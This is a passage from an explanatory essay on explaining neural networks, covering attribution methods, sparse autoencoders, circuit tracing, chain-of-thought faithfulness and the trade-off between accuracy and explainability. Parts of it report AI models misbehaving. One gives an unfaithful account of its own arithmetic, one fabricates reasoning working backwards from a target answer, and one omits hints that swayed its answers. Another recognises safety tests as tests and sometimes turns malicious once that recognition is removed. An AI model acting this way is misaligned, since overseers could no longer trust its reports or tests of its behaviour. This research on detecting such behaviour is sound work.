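Integrated Gradients did better on the numerical test than on visual inspection. The bird was still visible in its maps after many blocks had been randomised. But when the researchers took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the label, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The method multiplies gradients by the image itself, or by its difference from a baseline, so the image stays visible whatever the network does. Someone judging the maps by eye could have mistaken a randomised network's maps for those of the trained one.

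A map that fails these tests can't help a developer debug a network, because it would look the same if the network had learned nothing. Passing them is only weak evidence that a map is accurate, since a map can change whenever the weights change and still misrepresent them.

*Signal or noise?* compares several networks of the same kind, trained on the same heart data and differing only in their random starting points. All of them performed well, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. The attribution methods may still be accurate, because networks can produce the same outputs in different ways. The counting network and the difference network did so on every tested input, and faithful explanations of them should differ. But the result makes the maps a less promising way to learn about hearts, because a feature may matter in one network only because of its random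 starting point.

### Methods that disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled two explanations of a loan denial that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

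The researchers then measured the disagreement by running six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on models trained with four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, they compared the eleven words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of those words appeared at the same rank in both lists. For a network trained to reproduce COMPAS's ratings of defendants as high or low risk from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. For photographs, the results depended on how the researchers divided the image. LIME and SHAP, which worked with patches, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image, worked with single pixels and had a correlation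 of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is not an error, because the methods answer different questions, as the two loan models show. If LIME tries all four combinations of defects and halves a combination's weight in its fit for each defect changed, it gives each defect in model A about 0.67, compared with SHAP's 0.5. If all four combinations have equal weight, LIME also gives 0.5. If the weight falls very steeply with each change, the figure approaches 1, which is the right answer to the applicant's question, since curing either defect would lower his score by 1. For model B, both methods give 0.5 however the combinations are weighted. The methods agree when the inputs' effects simply add up but can diverge when inputs work in combination, and handling combinations is presumably a large part of why anyone uses a neural network instead of a weighted sum.

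So a data scientist faced with two conflicting explanations should first decide which question she wants answered. Krishna and colleagues found that few do. They showed about 25 people, from universities and companies, pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions and asked which one they would rely on if the two disagreed. In 86% of the responses, participants followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. When SHAP's explanation conflicted with another method's, they chose SHAP's two-thirds of the time.

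*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more about it. If training pushes the model towards something like model B, in which the inputs' effects add up, the agreement is real and the explanations should improve. But two methods can agree on a wrong explanation, so agreement alone is poor evidence of faithfulness.

### Explanations from an interested party

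When a company and a hospital develop a tool for detecting skin cancer, both want explanations that help doctors catch mistakes. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context. A bank and a customer it has turned down are in an adversarial context. The customer may use the explanation to contest the decision, so the bank is better off with an explanation that nobody can contest. Bordt and colleagues think post-hoc explanations have many uses in cooperative contexts but are "pointless or even harmful" in adversarial ones.

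Bordt and colleagues argue that even an honest bank can choose from many defensible explanations of a decision, because a complicated model has no unique true reason for it. The bank chooses the explanation method and its settings, and often the reference dataset that serves as the baseline. Because it trains the model, it can also influence the exact shape of the boundary between acceptance and refusal. To show how much the method alone matters, Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain the same prediction about one person in a standard dataset on incomes. SHAP gave a large share of the importance to the first of the twelve inputs, whereas a method called DiCE gave the largest share to the ninth.

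The choice of baseline has an equally strong effect on the loan example. Suppose the bank's reference customers are all young people with short histories and no missed payments. The applicant also has a short history, so replacing their value with his changes nothing. Model A's Shapley values become 0 for the short history and 1 for the missed payment. If the reference customers are older people with long histories who have each missed a payment, the values are 1 and 0. Including the original 0.5 and 0.5, the refusal has three correct explanations. A bank that feared an age discrimination complaint would prefer the one that gives the short history a value of 0.

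A regulator could remove some of this freedom by prescribing the method and the baseline, but the bank would still control the model. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can deliberately build a model for which LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations. This is possible because both methods query the model on invented applicants, which the model can treat differently from real ones.

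Bordt and colleagues also doubt that checking the explanations would help. An examiner with enough access to check their accuracy could test the decisions directly, for instance by changing an applicant's postcode and running the model again, and would then have little use for the explanations. This seems right about examiners, but applicants have no such access, and even a self-serving explanation can be useful to them. If the reason given is a missed payment, an applicant who has never missed one has found an error in his file.

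But he can't hold the bank to it, as he could hold a loan officer to a stated reason, because a Shapley value describes only one output. The bank can say that the missed payment accounted for half of his score and still consistently lend to another customer with a missed payment, because under model A a missed payment alone has no effect.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

These failures might be faults of particular methods that better ones would avoid. Several mathematical results suggest that some are not.

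*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2024) proves that a person who uses a complete and linear attribution method to infer how a model behaves will in some cases do no better than random guessing. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, and linear if its attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their separate attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

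This can happen even with a single input. Suppose a risk score depends only on income, the average score is 0.5, and an applicant scores 0.8. Completeness requires income's attribution to be the difference, 0.3, whatever the model. Two models can fit these numbers even if a small pay rise would lower the applicant's score in one and raise it in the other, because differences at incomes far from his can keep the average at 0.5. The attribution is 0.3 in both, so it cannot be used to predict whether a small pay rise would help him. A rich class of models contains both kinds, and more inputs create more ways for behaviour elsewhere to cancel out behaviour nearby. The two loan models have only four possible applicants, too few for the theorem to apply, but attribution fails for them in a similar way.

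The theorem concerns what can happen, and attributions may well be informative about many real models. But a user who has only the attribution can't tell whether her model is one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then querying the model repeatedly, which can work better than many of the more elaborate attribution methods. Checking whether the applicant would get the loan without the missed payment, for example, takes one query.

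Another result concerns recourse, meaning changes an applicant could make to turn a refusal into an acceptance. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that no single attribution method can, in general, both point to such changes and be robust, meaning that nearly identical applicants get nearly identical explanations. For example, a lender might accept requests for less than 10,000 euros, which it considers harmless, or for more than 50,000, which it secures against property. Somebody who asks for 29,000 should probably ask for less, and somebody who asks for 31,000 should ask for more. Between these amounts, the explanation has to flip suddenly or pass through zero, where it would give an applicant no direction. Counterexamples exist for LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and the result also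 covers counterfactual explanations. One solution Fokkema and colleagues discuss is to give people several explanations at once, so that an applicant in the middle would hear about both options.

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, a May 2026 preprint, Suzuki and Wang make a broader claim about explanations of any form. They argue that four conditions cannot all hold: the system works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program could use it to compute the probability of every output to any desired precision. Interpretability is hard to define, so they use shortness instead, because nobody can understand an explanation too long to read and remember.

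Leaving out smaller terms, their inequality is

E[ −log Q(Y|X) ] + E[ L·|e| ] ≥ E[ C(Y|X) ]

where E is the average over inputs X and their right outputs Y. Q(Y|X) is the probability that the model gives to the right output, so the first term is small for a good model. The length of the explanation is |e| characters, at up to L bits each. C(Y|X), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input.

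The proof uses an explanation as part of a program. Someone with a completely faithful explanation could reconstruct the model's probabilities and use them to encode outputs, giving likely outputs short codes. The explanation and the code together would specify the right output, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that does so. Suppose the right answers to some kind of question take 80,000 bits to specify, and the model predicts them well enough that their code takes only 10,000. The explanation then needs about 70,000 bits, or 10,000 characters at seven bits each.

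The inequality barely limits explanations of short outputs. A program that prints "refuse" is one line long, however complicated the applicant's file is, so the right-hand side is tiny and nothing prevents a short explanation of one loan decision. By Suzuki and Wang's definition, "refuse, with probability 0.97" would be completely faithful for that file, although nobody could learn from it why the loan was refused. The theorem matters for explanations of long outputs, such as essays, images, or all the lender's decisions taken together. It doesn't establish that any real environment is complex enough, because no one can calculate C(Y|X) in practice. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that real environments are, and point out that no program wrote good text until large language models arrived.

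They conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. They leave open how good a partial explanation can be. Rudin's simpler argument, which Hatherley and colleagues quote, goes too far in claiming that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the model. "It counts the inputs that are on and gives 1 if the count is one" is a faithful account of what the counting network does with its four possible inputs, and it is much easier to read than nine weights. No one knows how far the behaviour of a network with billions of weights can be compressed in this way.

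### The case for imperfect explanations

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a network does, but defend them. In a 2024 study that they cite, Senoner and colleagues had radiologists look for lung lesions on chest X-rays with the help of an AI system. Those who also saw saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the system's output. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Wang and Yin (2021) found that explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change if its input changed.

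The philosopher Andrés Páez points to a precedent in science, where idealised models and thought experiments help people understand things despite being literally false. Hatherley and colleagues add that a doctor can combine the explanation with figures on the system's reliability and with what they call an institutional explanation, which covers how the developers designed the system and what they did to avoid bias. Together, these would give her evidence to justify her own decision, even if she could not fully explain the network's output.

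The evidence is mixed, as Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge. Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that placebo explanations, which contain no information about the recommendation, can produce as much self-reported trust as real ones. Vered and colleagues (2023) found that explanations sometimes made people rely on a system less critically, and in a 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues, some teams did worse with explanations than without. Hatherley and colleagues suggest precautions, such as making doctors record their own judgement before they see the system's. They also reply that human explanations can be biased and cause overconfidence too. That is true, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the software would still need a trial like Senoner's on its own kind of case.

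All of this evidence about doctors comes from a cooperative context, in which the radiologist and the hospital both want the right diagnosis. Researchers can count how often her diagnosis is right, so they can test whether a map helps her without first settling whether it is faithful. The corresponding test for a refused loan applicant would be whether people who act on the explanation get the loan when they reapply, but the bank has little reason to run it.

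## What interpretability research can and cannot explain

Interpretability researchers look inside a network, whereas LIME and SHAP only query it. The researchers record the network's activations, look for patterns that match concepts people can name, and change those patterns to see whether the output changes. Because they have access to the weights, they can check an explanation of an answer against the computation that produced it. They have explained some individual answers this way, including how one language model adds two numbers, but they still cannot explain most of what such models do.

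### Probes

A probe is a small formula that researchers train to detect one concept in a network's activations. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a language model registers that a request is harmful. She collects several thousand requests, labels each one harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and records the activations at some layer. She then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that

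p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

comes out close to 1 for the harmful requests and close to 0 for the others. Here a is the list of activations, and w·a is their weighted sum. Researchers call this a linear probe.

The layer that packed three ideas into two numbers represented A as (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87). A probe on this layer with w = (10, 0) and b = −2.5 gives p = 0.999 when only A is present and p = 0.001 when only B or only C is present.

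The engineer checks a probe by trying it on requests she did not use to fit it, preferably of a different kind. If it works on them, the activations contain information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but she still doesn't know whether the model uses that information. Suppose we add a third middle unit to the counting network, max(0, x1), and give it an output weight of 0. A probe can read x1 from that unit perfectly, although the unit has no effect on the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, makes the same point about probes in general, and adds that each one measures only the concept a researcher chose. A probe also depends on the examples used to fit it. If all the harmful requests were rude, it may detect rudeness, much as the wolf classifier detected snow.

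### Sparse autoencoders

An engineer who doesn't know which concepts to look for can train a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few patterns from a long list. Researchers call the items on the list features. The calculation has two steps:

f = max(0, W₁·a + b₁)

â = W₂·f + b₂

The first step turns the activations a into feature strengths f, most of which should be zero. The second tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths, and â is the result. Training adjusts both sets of weights to make this loss as small as possible:

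Loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, and the engineer chooses λ to set the weight of this penalty. She also has to fix the length of the patterns in W₂, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the patterns huge.

The penalty makes the features likely to match ideas. Suppose the list contains a pattern for idea B and the plain patterns (−1, 0) and (0, 1). The autoencoder can rebuild B from its own pattern at strength 1, for a penalty of λ, or from the two plain patterns at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the one with the lower penalty, which uses B's own pattern.

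The same penalty also distorts the result. If the true strength of an idea is 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the autoencoder gives a strength of 0.9. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues designed a variant to reduce such side effects in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Another distortion is harder to remove. When A and B occur together, the layer's two numbers are (0.5, 0.87). Rebuilding them from the patterns for A and B incurs a penalty of 2λ, but using a separate pattern for "A with B" would incur only λ. A long enough list may therefore include a feature for the combination even if the network handles the two ideas separately.

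Something like this seems to happen in practice. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied a method closely related to the sparse autoencoder to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The features became more specific as the list grew longer.

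Researchers also have to label each feature themselves, by reading the texts on which it is most active, and they can get the label wrong. Ameisen and colleagues first took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found the mistake because they could plot the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. A wrong label on a "harmful request" feature could go unnoticed, because nobody can list every possible harmful request.

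An interpretable feature may not reflect anything the network has learned. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues ran a check similar to the one that exposed faulty saliency maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and an automated scoring system rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. This can happen because text has patterns of its own, and even a random network passes some of them on. Interpretable features alone therefore don't prove that a researcher has found the model's concepts.

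Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly in practical tests. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from those used in training. Linear probes also need much less compute. The team then deprioritized fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025 it announced that it would choose its work by practical usefulness instead of aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks.

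In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result on a wider range of detection tasks. Sparse autoencoders sometimes outperformed other methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. They had also looked promising for spotting spurious correlations, such as the one between snow and wolves, until simpler methods turned out to do about as well. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that they had wanted sparse autoencoders to do better, but promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough baseline.

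These tests are a little unfair to sparse autoencoders, because in each one the researchers already knew what to detect and had labelled examples of it. The best argument for the method is that researchers can use it to form hypotheses they hadn't thought of, but a hypothesis about why a model gave an answer still needs its own test.

### Changing the activations

Researchers usually test whether a pattern in a model's activations affects its output by intervening on the pattern. They run the model, change the pattern partway through, and let the rest of the computation continue. If the output changes as they predicted, the pattern has a causal role, which probing cannot show.

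Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have memorised the connection between the two cities, or it could have worked out Texas first. To test this, they suppressed its features for Texas and put in the features for California that it used on a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence of an intermediate step, because swapping the state would not have changed the answer if the model had only memorised "Dallas, Austin". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses the shortcut as well.

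Lindsey and colleagues tried the same approach on a medical question. The prompt described a woman thirty weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right of her abdomen and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, a warning sign of the dangerous pregnancy complication preeclampsia. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active, and the pregnancy contributed most to activating them. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a bile duct disorder, the other diagnosis whose features had been active. This explanation is much closer to what a doctor would want to know than a saliency map is, but the researchers stress that it was a textbook case and that nobody should trust a model's medical answers on this basis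 without an expert.

Researchers who intervene on a network assume that the altered network still shows how the normal one works. They often set a feature to a negative multiple of its usual value, which the network may never reach by itself. The output might then change because they have disrupted the computation in general. This is less likely if the output changes to a specific and sensible alternative, such as Sacramento instead of Austin, than if it becomes nonsense.

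### Tracing a circuit

A circuit is a set of features and connections that together produce some behaviour. Finding one among millions of features by trial and error would take a very long time, so Ameisen and colleagues developed a way to draw a map first and test it afterwards.

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information from one word to another, and a block of units like those in the counting network processes the information at each word. Ameisen and colleagues trained a replacement for the blocks, which they call a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, while a transcoder reads what goes into a block and predicts what comes out, so its features stand in for the computation itself. Its loss has the same two parts as before:

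Loss = Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ·Σ tanh(c·‖w‖·f)

Here y is the real output of a block, ŷ is the transcoder's approximation of it, f is the strength of a feature, ‖w‖ is the size of its effect on later layers, and c is a constant. The sums run over all layers, and the second also runs over all features. The function tanh levels off at 1, so once a feature is clearly active, making it stronger adds almost nothing to the penalty.

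To study one prompt, the researchers run the original model and record where its attention went and the transcoder's error at each point. They then build a version of the replacement that copies the attention and adds the errors back in as "error nodes". This version gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. Because everything else is held fixed, each feature's effect on a later one is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 1.5. Ameisen and colleagues draw all these contributions as arrows and call the result an attribution graph.

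A graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so a program removes the features that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. A researcher then groups similar features by hand, interprets the graph, and tests the main conclusions by intervening in the original model. This test is essential because the graph describes the replacement model. The error nodes guarantee that both models give the same output on the prompt, so matching outputs are not evidence that the models work the same way.

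### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku is given the sum 36 + 59, it answers 95. The attribution graph shows two main calculations running in parallel, which differs from the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, and carrying the 1 to add to 3 and 5.

When the model adds 36 and 59, one line of computation approximates the sum. Features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other line uses only the final digits. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Together these give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5, without the model ever carrying a 1.

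Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing parts of the calculation. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model output 98. The approximate line still put the answer in the nineties, and the final digit matched that of 9 plus 9, which is 18. When they suppressed the final 9 instead, the model output 91, although the same logic predicts 92, from 6 plus 6. The account is therefore right that the two lines are separate, but it doesn't fully explain how the model produces the final digit.

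The model also uses its addition feature for 6 and 9 outside explicit sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995, and the model used its addition features to predict it. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Testing the model's arithmetic from outside would not have revealed that its citations depend on the same features.

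Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the textbook method but not the one it had used. The reply was plausible but unfaithful, like the reasons people gave for their ratings of Jill, and the cause is probably similar. The model learned to add by getting sums right and learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but nothing in training required its explanations to match its method. A company that asks its own model why it turned someone down should likewise expect an account of how people usually explain such decisions.

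### What tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as successes that capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The prompts were mostly short, and the model was small. An investigator who starts from a particular harmful output can't choose an easier prompt, so her chances of getting such insight may well be worse than one in four.

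The replacement is also incomplete. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, and its reconstruction of the blocks' outputs still had an average error of 21.7%. The missing part could be unimportant detail or the step that decided the answer, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the reasoning the transcoder captured. A harsher test is to run the replacement without adding the errors back in. In this test, the replacement for a smaller model with 18 layers chose the same next word as the original on 50% of prompts, from a set that excluded prompts the original got wrong or that were easy for it.

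Sometimes the method misses the part of the computation that matters. When the researchers gave Haiku a request, written in scrambled capitals, for password-stealing software, it refused. They could not trace the refusal back to the request because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The transcoder had been trained on ordinary text and could not represent scrambled text. People who want to misuse a model are especially likely to write in unusual ways, so the method may be weakest on the prompts that most need explaining.

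The method also does not explain attention, which it only copies. When Haiku was asked to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, it chose B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks option B as correct but did not show how the model determined that B was correct. Ameisen and colleagues found that this gap made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

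Even where a graph looks complete, its predictions are only roughly right. Ameisen and colleagues switched off individual features and compared the effects on other features with the influence their graphs had assigned. They found a rank correlation of 0.72. The predictions were reasonable for effects one layer later but much worse over many layers. In the case studies, the researchers usually tried each intervention over several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect, which makes the graphs look somewhat better than they are.

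A trained person can usually understand a graph in one or two hours, plus time for the tests. That is quick for research but very slow for explaining the decisions of a system that makes thousands a day.

### More than one circuit can fit

Suppose a circuit is complete, and that it passes its tests. It may still not be the only one that does. The two small networks from earlier can be combined into one:

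y = ½·(counting network) + ½·(difference network)

The program answers "yes" whenever y is above 0.4, which is correct for all four possible inputs. One researcher switches off the difference half, sees that all four answers stay the same, and reports that the network counts its inputs. Another switches off the counting half, gets the same result, and reports that the network compares them. Each has found a circuit that is enough to produce the behaviour. Neither half is necessary, so someone who tested for a cause by switching off one half at a time would conclude that neither half matters.

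The choice between the two reports matters for inputs other than the four. For 0.5 and 0.5, the counting half alone gives 0.5, a "yes", and the difference half alone gives 0, a "no". The full network gives 0.5 and answers "yes", so the second researcher would predict its answer wrongly.

The evidence may not single out one explanation, which is known as the identifiability problem. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed that this problem occurs in trained networks small enough for them to list every candidate. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. No one can list all the candidates in a large language model, but Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms on almost every prompt they studied, including the two routes from Dallas to Austin.

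This matters less for explaining a decision than for supporting a claim such as "the model refuses harmful requests because it recognises harm". Both researchers would be right that their half contributed to the decision, and an applicant can learn whether his missed payment counted without a unique description of the circuit. But if another circuit fits the same tests as the one used to support the claim about harm, the model may stop refusing when the requests change.

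### Unspoken concepts

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues used a tool they call the Jacobian lens to study which words a model is disposed to say at a given moment, whether or not it ends up saying them. They did not try to map a whole computation.

A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each number in one list changes when each number in another list changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues computed it for a thousand prompts, from the activations h at some layer to the activations in the last layer, at the same word and at every later word, and took the average, J. The readout is then

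scores = softmax( W·norm(J·h) )

The matrix W is the model's own last step, which turns activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The function norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, giving a ranked list of words. Averaging over many prompts identifies what a pattern generally leads the model to produce, rather than what it led to once. After J has been computed, reading a layer takes one extra multiplication, so the lens takes far less computation than an attribution graph.

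The words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read made-up search results, the list included "fake", "fraud" and "injection". In some safety tests it included "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed those patterns, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it previously had not. This is a problem for anyone who relies on such tests, and the model's answers would not have revealed it.

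Interventions show that these patterns affect some of the model's outputs but not others. While the model was processing a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model named French as the passage's language and the franc as the country's old currency, but it continued the passage in Spanish. Its answers about the passage and its continuation of it therefore depended on different patterns. Anthropic writes in a summary of the work that models do most things, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, without these patterns.

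Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the central findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), he writes that he expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also to produce many false positives and miss important things. He adds that basically no existing technique reliably helps in any given investigation. His replication deserves considerable weight because he works for a competitor and his own team had published the negative result on sparse autoencoders.

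Gurnee and colleagues are cautious about monitoring too. The lens can identify a concept only if the model's vocabulary has a single word, or piece of a word, for it. It shows that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are active but not how they are related, and its lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. They also warn that a model could learn a harmful behaviour so well that it carries it out automatically, as it does with grammar, and the lens would then show nothing.

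### Chain of thought as an explanation

Most people who want to know why a language model gave an answer will never use interpretability tools. They will read its chain of thought, which is in plain language and takes no extra work to obtain. The model generates this text before the answer and takes it as input while producing the answer, so the text can be part of the cause. That is an advantage over the model's account of how it added 36 and 59, which came after the answer.

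A model's written reasoning can also be constructed to reach an answer the model already had. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Haiku had a target answer for a calculation it could not do. It worked backwards from the target, made up an intermediate value that would lead there, and wrote the steps in the normal order. A reader of the text alone would see an ordinary calculation, and only the attribution graph showed that Haiku had worked backwards.

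In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's chain of thought mentions something that influenced its answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but the experiment's design is as useful as its figures because it needs no access to the weights and establishes the influence by comparing answers, without relying on the model's own account.

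Chains of thought still have some value despite these results. A model can easily use a hint silently, but it cannot do the same with a long calculation, because its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can carry out before producing the next word. Anything longer has to go through the text it writes. A chain of thought should therefore be more informative about a complicated plan than about a bias that acts in one step, such as a preference for applicants with certain names. Unfortunately, a rejected applicant will often suspect a one-step bias. People seem to have a similar limit. In their part of the commentary, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache say that human introspection is real but largely restricted to slow, step-by-step thinking.

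How far a chain of thought can be trusted also depends on whether people can still read it. Hinton worries that AI systems will develop a language of their own, which could make their reasoning unreadable. Atakishiyev and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the reasoning models show users is faithful. For now, an admission in a chain of thought, such as a plan to cheat on a test, is good reason to investigate, but the absence of an admission is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

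### Which questions have answers now

An investigator's chances of getting an answer depend mostly on what she asks. The table assumes she has full access to the model's weights, which outsiders rarely have for the leading commercial systems.

| Question | How far researchers can answer it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which concept was active? | Often, if someone has named the concept and has labelled examples of it. Less reliably if nobody knew what to look for. | Linear probes worked well for harmful intent in the test by Smith and colleagues. The lens of Gurnee and colleagues finds unexpected concepts, but only those with one-word names, and with false positives. |
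| Why did the model give this output? | In part, for a minority of mostly short prompts, after hours of expert work. | Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts and confirmed the main steps by intervention. The replacement model of Ameisen and colleagues leaves attention unexplained. |
| Is a harmful behaviour absent? | Hardly at all. Finding it proves that it is there, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence. | Lindsey and colleagues say that such a search should shift opinion only very modestly, because their method could easily have missed the problem. |
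| What will the model do in a new setting? | Rarely. A known mechanism suggests a prediction, which somebody then has to test in that setting. | The addition feature correctly predicted an effect on journal citations. But a circuit that fits every tested input can fail on others, and transcoders do badly on unusual text. |

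## Whether tested performance can replace explanation

Researchers can explain only a minority of a large network's outputs, so a hospital that insisted on explanations would mostly have to do without such networks. Hinton would rather judge them by results. On Twitter on 20 February 2020, he imagined a black-box AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works but cures 90% of cancer patients, and a human surgeon who cures 80%, and asked, "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?" *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, an essay on medical evidence, reproduces the question.

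No such AI surgeon exists, but the question helps show what the case for accepting tested performance in place of explanation depends on. Chicago Booth's *Why AI Can't Yet Perform in the Operating Room* reports that experienced surgeons still vastly outperform current AI models, and that even non-experts are far better than the models at spotting surgical tools.

### Four premises

Most people presumably answer no. Their reasoning needs four premises:

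1. The 90% and the 80% come from a fair comparison.
2. The figures apply to the patient who has to choose.
3. No available surgeon both cures 90% and can explain the work.
4. An explanation is worth less to the patient than ten more percentage points of being cured.

If all four are true, a ban would leave ten more patients in every hundred uncured. But someone who wants the AI surgeon to be legal can also want its makers to explain as much as they can.

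A comparison between an AI and a human can be unfair even when the results are counted correctly. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo notes in *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) that the most difficult patients may go to the human. Suppose an AI surgeon and a human surgeon each cure 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones. If easy cases make up five in six of the AI's patients but only half of the human's, the AI cures 90% overall and the human 80%. A trial that assigned patients at random would find no difference between them. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem with a system for fertility treatment, whose reported score was too high because the test sample contained many obvious cases.

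Members of the public seem to accept the fourth premise in medicine but not in every field. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, with a total of 36 jurors. For stroke care, 86% of jurors preferred the system that put accuracy ahead of explanation, and 92% did for kidney transplants. For recruitment and criminal justice, most jurors gave explanation at least as much weight as accuracy.

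There is a good reason to treat those cases differently, whether or not the jurors had it in mind. A hospital can count the patients who are cured, but an employer never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job, and a prisoner who stays in prison can't show that he would have stayed out of trouble. Performance figures for a system that makes hiring or release decisions therefore leave out many of the people it may have wronged.

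### Whether the better surgeon has to be a black box

Cynthia Rudin, who builds readable models, objects to the third premise. She and the historian Joanna Radin describe a similar question put to a conference audience in 2018. The audience chose between a human surgeon who could explain everything but had a 15% chance of causing the patient's death, and a robot that could not answer questions but had a 2% chance of failure. All but one person voted for the robot. Rudin and Radin call this a false choice, because nobody had said why the robot needed to be a black box. They point out that a patient with a clotting disorder would want to tell the robot about it before the operation.

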